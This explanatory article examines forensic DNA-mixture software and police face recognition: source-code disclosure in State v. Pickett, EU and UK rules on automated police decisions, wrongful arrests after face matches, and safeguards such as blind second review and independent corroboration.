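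The developers have the better argument about which figure to report, because a laboratory should choose its threshold from tests on known samples, before it knows whom the result will help. Thompson's point about disclosure still seems sound, since a court that hears "24" should also know that a defensible change in the threshold changes the figure to 125,000.

The developers recommend that a scientist compare the suspect's profile with the chart before running any software, and decide whether the comparison supports inclusion, exclusion or neither. In this case, the chart had 11 faint peaks between 25 and 40 units, and only four matched the accused. An analyst can see that without a computer, and would have reason to question a program that strongly favoured inclusion.

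### Should the defence see the source code?

In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police found a revolver and a ski mask along the route one of the men, Corey Pickett, took as he fled. Conventional DNA analysis linked Pickett to part of the mask, but the samples from the revolver were unsuitable for it. A computer program, TrueAllele, identified Pickett as a source of DNA on both items. The defence asked to examine the program's source code, but the trial judge refused because the code was a trade secret.

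An appeal court reversed that decision in Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). It held that when prosecutors rely on novel software of this kind, the defence may inspect the code and related documents, such as bug reports and test records, if it shows a particular need for them. A judge deciding whether it has done so should consider:

- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from expert testimony
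- how specific the request is
- how the court can protect the company's intellectual property, for example with an order that forbids the expert to share the code
- any other relevant facts of the case.

The judges said an inspection had shown in 2017 that New York City's own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, didn't work as intended, after prosecutors had used it in thousands of cases. They also said analysts had found misleading coding errors in STRmix in 2015. STRmix (2021) published a four-page response disputing comments about its software in the Pickett case.

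Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information. They also objected that the judges had disregarded numerous validation studies, which is the developers' main argument too. A laboratory can test a program's accuracy by giving it DNA mixtures from known people and counting the mistakes. Reading the code is slow, since TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, and even flawless code can implement a poor statistical model.

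The argument is persuasive for the kinds of samples that have been tested. STRmix has undergone extensive testing, and *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a review of the field, reports that a study of 2,825 mixtures by 31 laboratories found consistent performance. But good results on mixtures of two or three people are little evidence of how the software will perform on a faint mixture of five, and tests may miss a fault that appears only in unusual samples. An expert who can read the code may find such a fault and then design a sample to expose it.

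Outsiders also have difficulty checking the validation. Butler and colleagues call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for mixtures, provided that the laboratory has tested it on known samples as complex as the one in the case. But they found that the public data lacked the detail needed to assess it independently. NIST declined several laboratories' invitations to look at their data privately, because the public would then have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories. Butler and colleagues also found that proficiency tests for analysts mostly use simple samples, so an analyst can pass without showing skill with the difficult mixtures for which laboratories need the software.

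A defence expert would ideally have the code, the validation data and a working copy of the program. The expert could use the working copy to test DNA mixtures that resemble the evidence, which is often quicker than reading the code and more relevant to the case.

### What the law requires of police

Police investigations in the EU are governed by a separate directive from the GDPR. Its Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. EU or national law can authorise exceptions if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Decisions based on genetic or biometric data also need "suitable measures" to protect the person, a looser condition than the GDPR's requirement of explicit consent or substantial public interest. However, the directive bans outright any profiling that uses sensitive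 data and results in discrimination.

An arrest has an adverse legal effect. Article 11 doesn't apply if a detective weighs the evidence before ordering the arrest, but if the detective simply forwards the computer's top candidate for arrest, a lawyer could argue that the software made the decision.

The UK rules for police are in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which have been fully in force since February 2026. A significant decision that uses sensitive data, such as a DNA profile, cannot be solely automated unless the person explicitly consents or the law requires or authorises it. The person normally has the same safeguards as under the general UK rules, including the chance to respond. Police may withhold these safeguards when necessary to protect an investigation, but someone must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, and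 has to look for any alibi without hearing from the suspect.

The EU's Prüm II regulation of 2024 lets police in one member state search DNA profiles, fingerprints and facial images held in another. A qualified member of staff in the searching country must confirm a match before the other country hands over the person's name and other details. The reviewer can meaningfully check a match between two clean DNA profiles by comparing about 20 pairs of numbers. A face search returns a list of candidates, and the reviewer has to judge whether any of them is the person in the picture.

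The AI Act goes further for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. From December 2027, Article 14(5) will bar anyone from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But EU or national legislators can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and mistakes in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty. Article 26 also forbids police to take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a face search of recorded images. The two-person rule probably doesn't cover a laboratory's DNA comparison, since it is meant for systems such as face recognition.

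### Arrests after someone had checked the face

Face recognition software converts a face into a numerical template and ranks the images in a database by how similar their templates are. It usually returns candidates, and if the offender's photograph isn't in the database, all of them are innocent. Florida's FACES system searches about 40 million mugshots and driving licence photographs. If software gave a very high score to just one wrong face in a million, a search of that size would produce about 40 innocent lookalikes.

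ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), which civil liberties lawyers filed for Robert Dillon, counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect face matches. In several cases, an officer had looked at the match and agreed with it. New Jersey police arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 after an officer confirmed a match by eye. Parks spent ten days in jail, although he had been miles from the crime and had an alibi the police could have verified.

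Dillon, a crab fisherman, lives more than 300 miles from the restaurant where a man had tried to lure a child. According to the complaint, which a court has yet to rule on, the software gave the match a score of 93%. This measures how similar two templates are, and doesn't mean there is a 93% chance that they show the same person. The investigating officer allegedly left several facts out of the warrant application:

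- The picture from the restaurant's camera was poor.
- The suspect was said to be a "regular" there.
- Number-plate cameras hadn't recorded Dillon's vehicles in the area around that time.
- Dillon's distinctive features differed from the suspect's.

The officer did seek a second opinion, by showing a witness a set of photographs that included Dillon's. The complaint explains that this is a poor test because the software picks someone who looks like the offender, and police then add photographs of people who look like that person. The software's candidate will therefore usually resemble the offender more than anyone else in the set. When the witness picks the same face, the choice looks like independent confirmation but may only repeat the software's mistake. Police had used such a line-up in more than half of the 15 cases.

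The sheriff's office that runs FACES replied that face recognition alone can never justify an arrest, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. The local police had a similar written policy, but according to the complaint, it didn't specify what other evidence officers should obtain or require a supervisor to review the warrant application.

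A federal judge has since taken a similar view of the law. Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in a Kentucky jail over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026 the judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge was only deciding whether to dismiss the case, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the detective is liable.

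Police can arrest the wrong person even when facial recognition software identifies a face correctly. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a sex offender who copied a supermarket assistant manager's photographs from Facebook and sent them to an undercover officer. The software correctly identified the manager, but police wrongly assumed that he had sent the photographs. Two trained reviewers, working separately as Article 14(5) requires, would presumably have confirmed the match. They could have tested the assumption only by finding out who controlled the account that sent them.

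DNA evidence can mislead in the same way. A laboratory may correctly find a man's DNA on a knife that he touched in a shop a week before someone else used it in a crime. A second analyst who repeats the laboratory work will get the same result.

### What a second reviewer needs

In the experiments on automation bias, reviewers were easily swayed by a computer's answer, so the second reviewer should not know the first result. A face examiner could receive the crime-scene image and several candidates in random order, without scores. A DNA analyst could decide how many people contributed, and which peaks are real, before seeing the suspect's DNA profile. This would stop the analyst from unconsciously accepting a doubtful peak because it fits the suspect's profile.

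The detective needs evidence other than the comparison. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes asking what reliable, independently obtained evidence would connect the person to the offence without the software's suggestion. According to the complaint, almost no such evidence connected Dillon to the restaurant. Detroit accepted a similar rule in a 2024 settlement, which requires independent evidence before police seek a warrant. The rule will sometimes delay the arrest of a guilty person, but police can still use the match to decide where to look.

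The defence often has the strongest reason of any reviewer to look for a mistake, but it can't do so without disclosure. In 2015 police in Jacksonville arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 drug sale after a FACES search. The software had assigned the match low confidence, according to Dillon's complaint, but an analyst sent officers Lynch's photograph and criminal record. Lynch said the match was false, but he couldn't get enough information before trial to challenge it.

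For a face search, useful disclosure would include the original image, any edits to it, and the full list of candidates with their scores. For DNA, it would include the software's settings, the results of every run, and validation data for similar samples. Disclosure depends on police keeping a record of the search. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, reports in *Police use of inaccurate facial recognition risks misidentification and wrongful arrests*, its response to an official inspection, that UK officers have failed to log searches of recorded images. Without a log, a suspect may never learn that the investigation began with a computer-generated lead.
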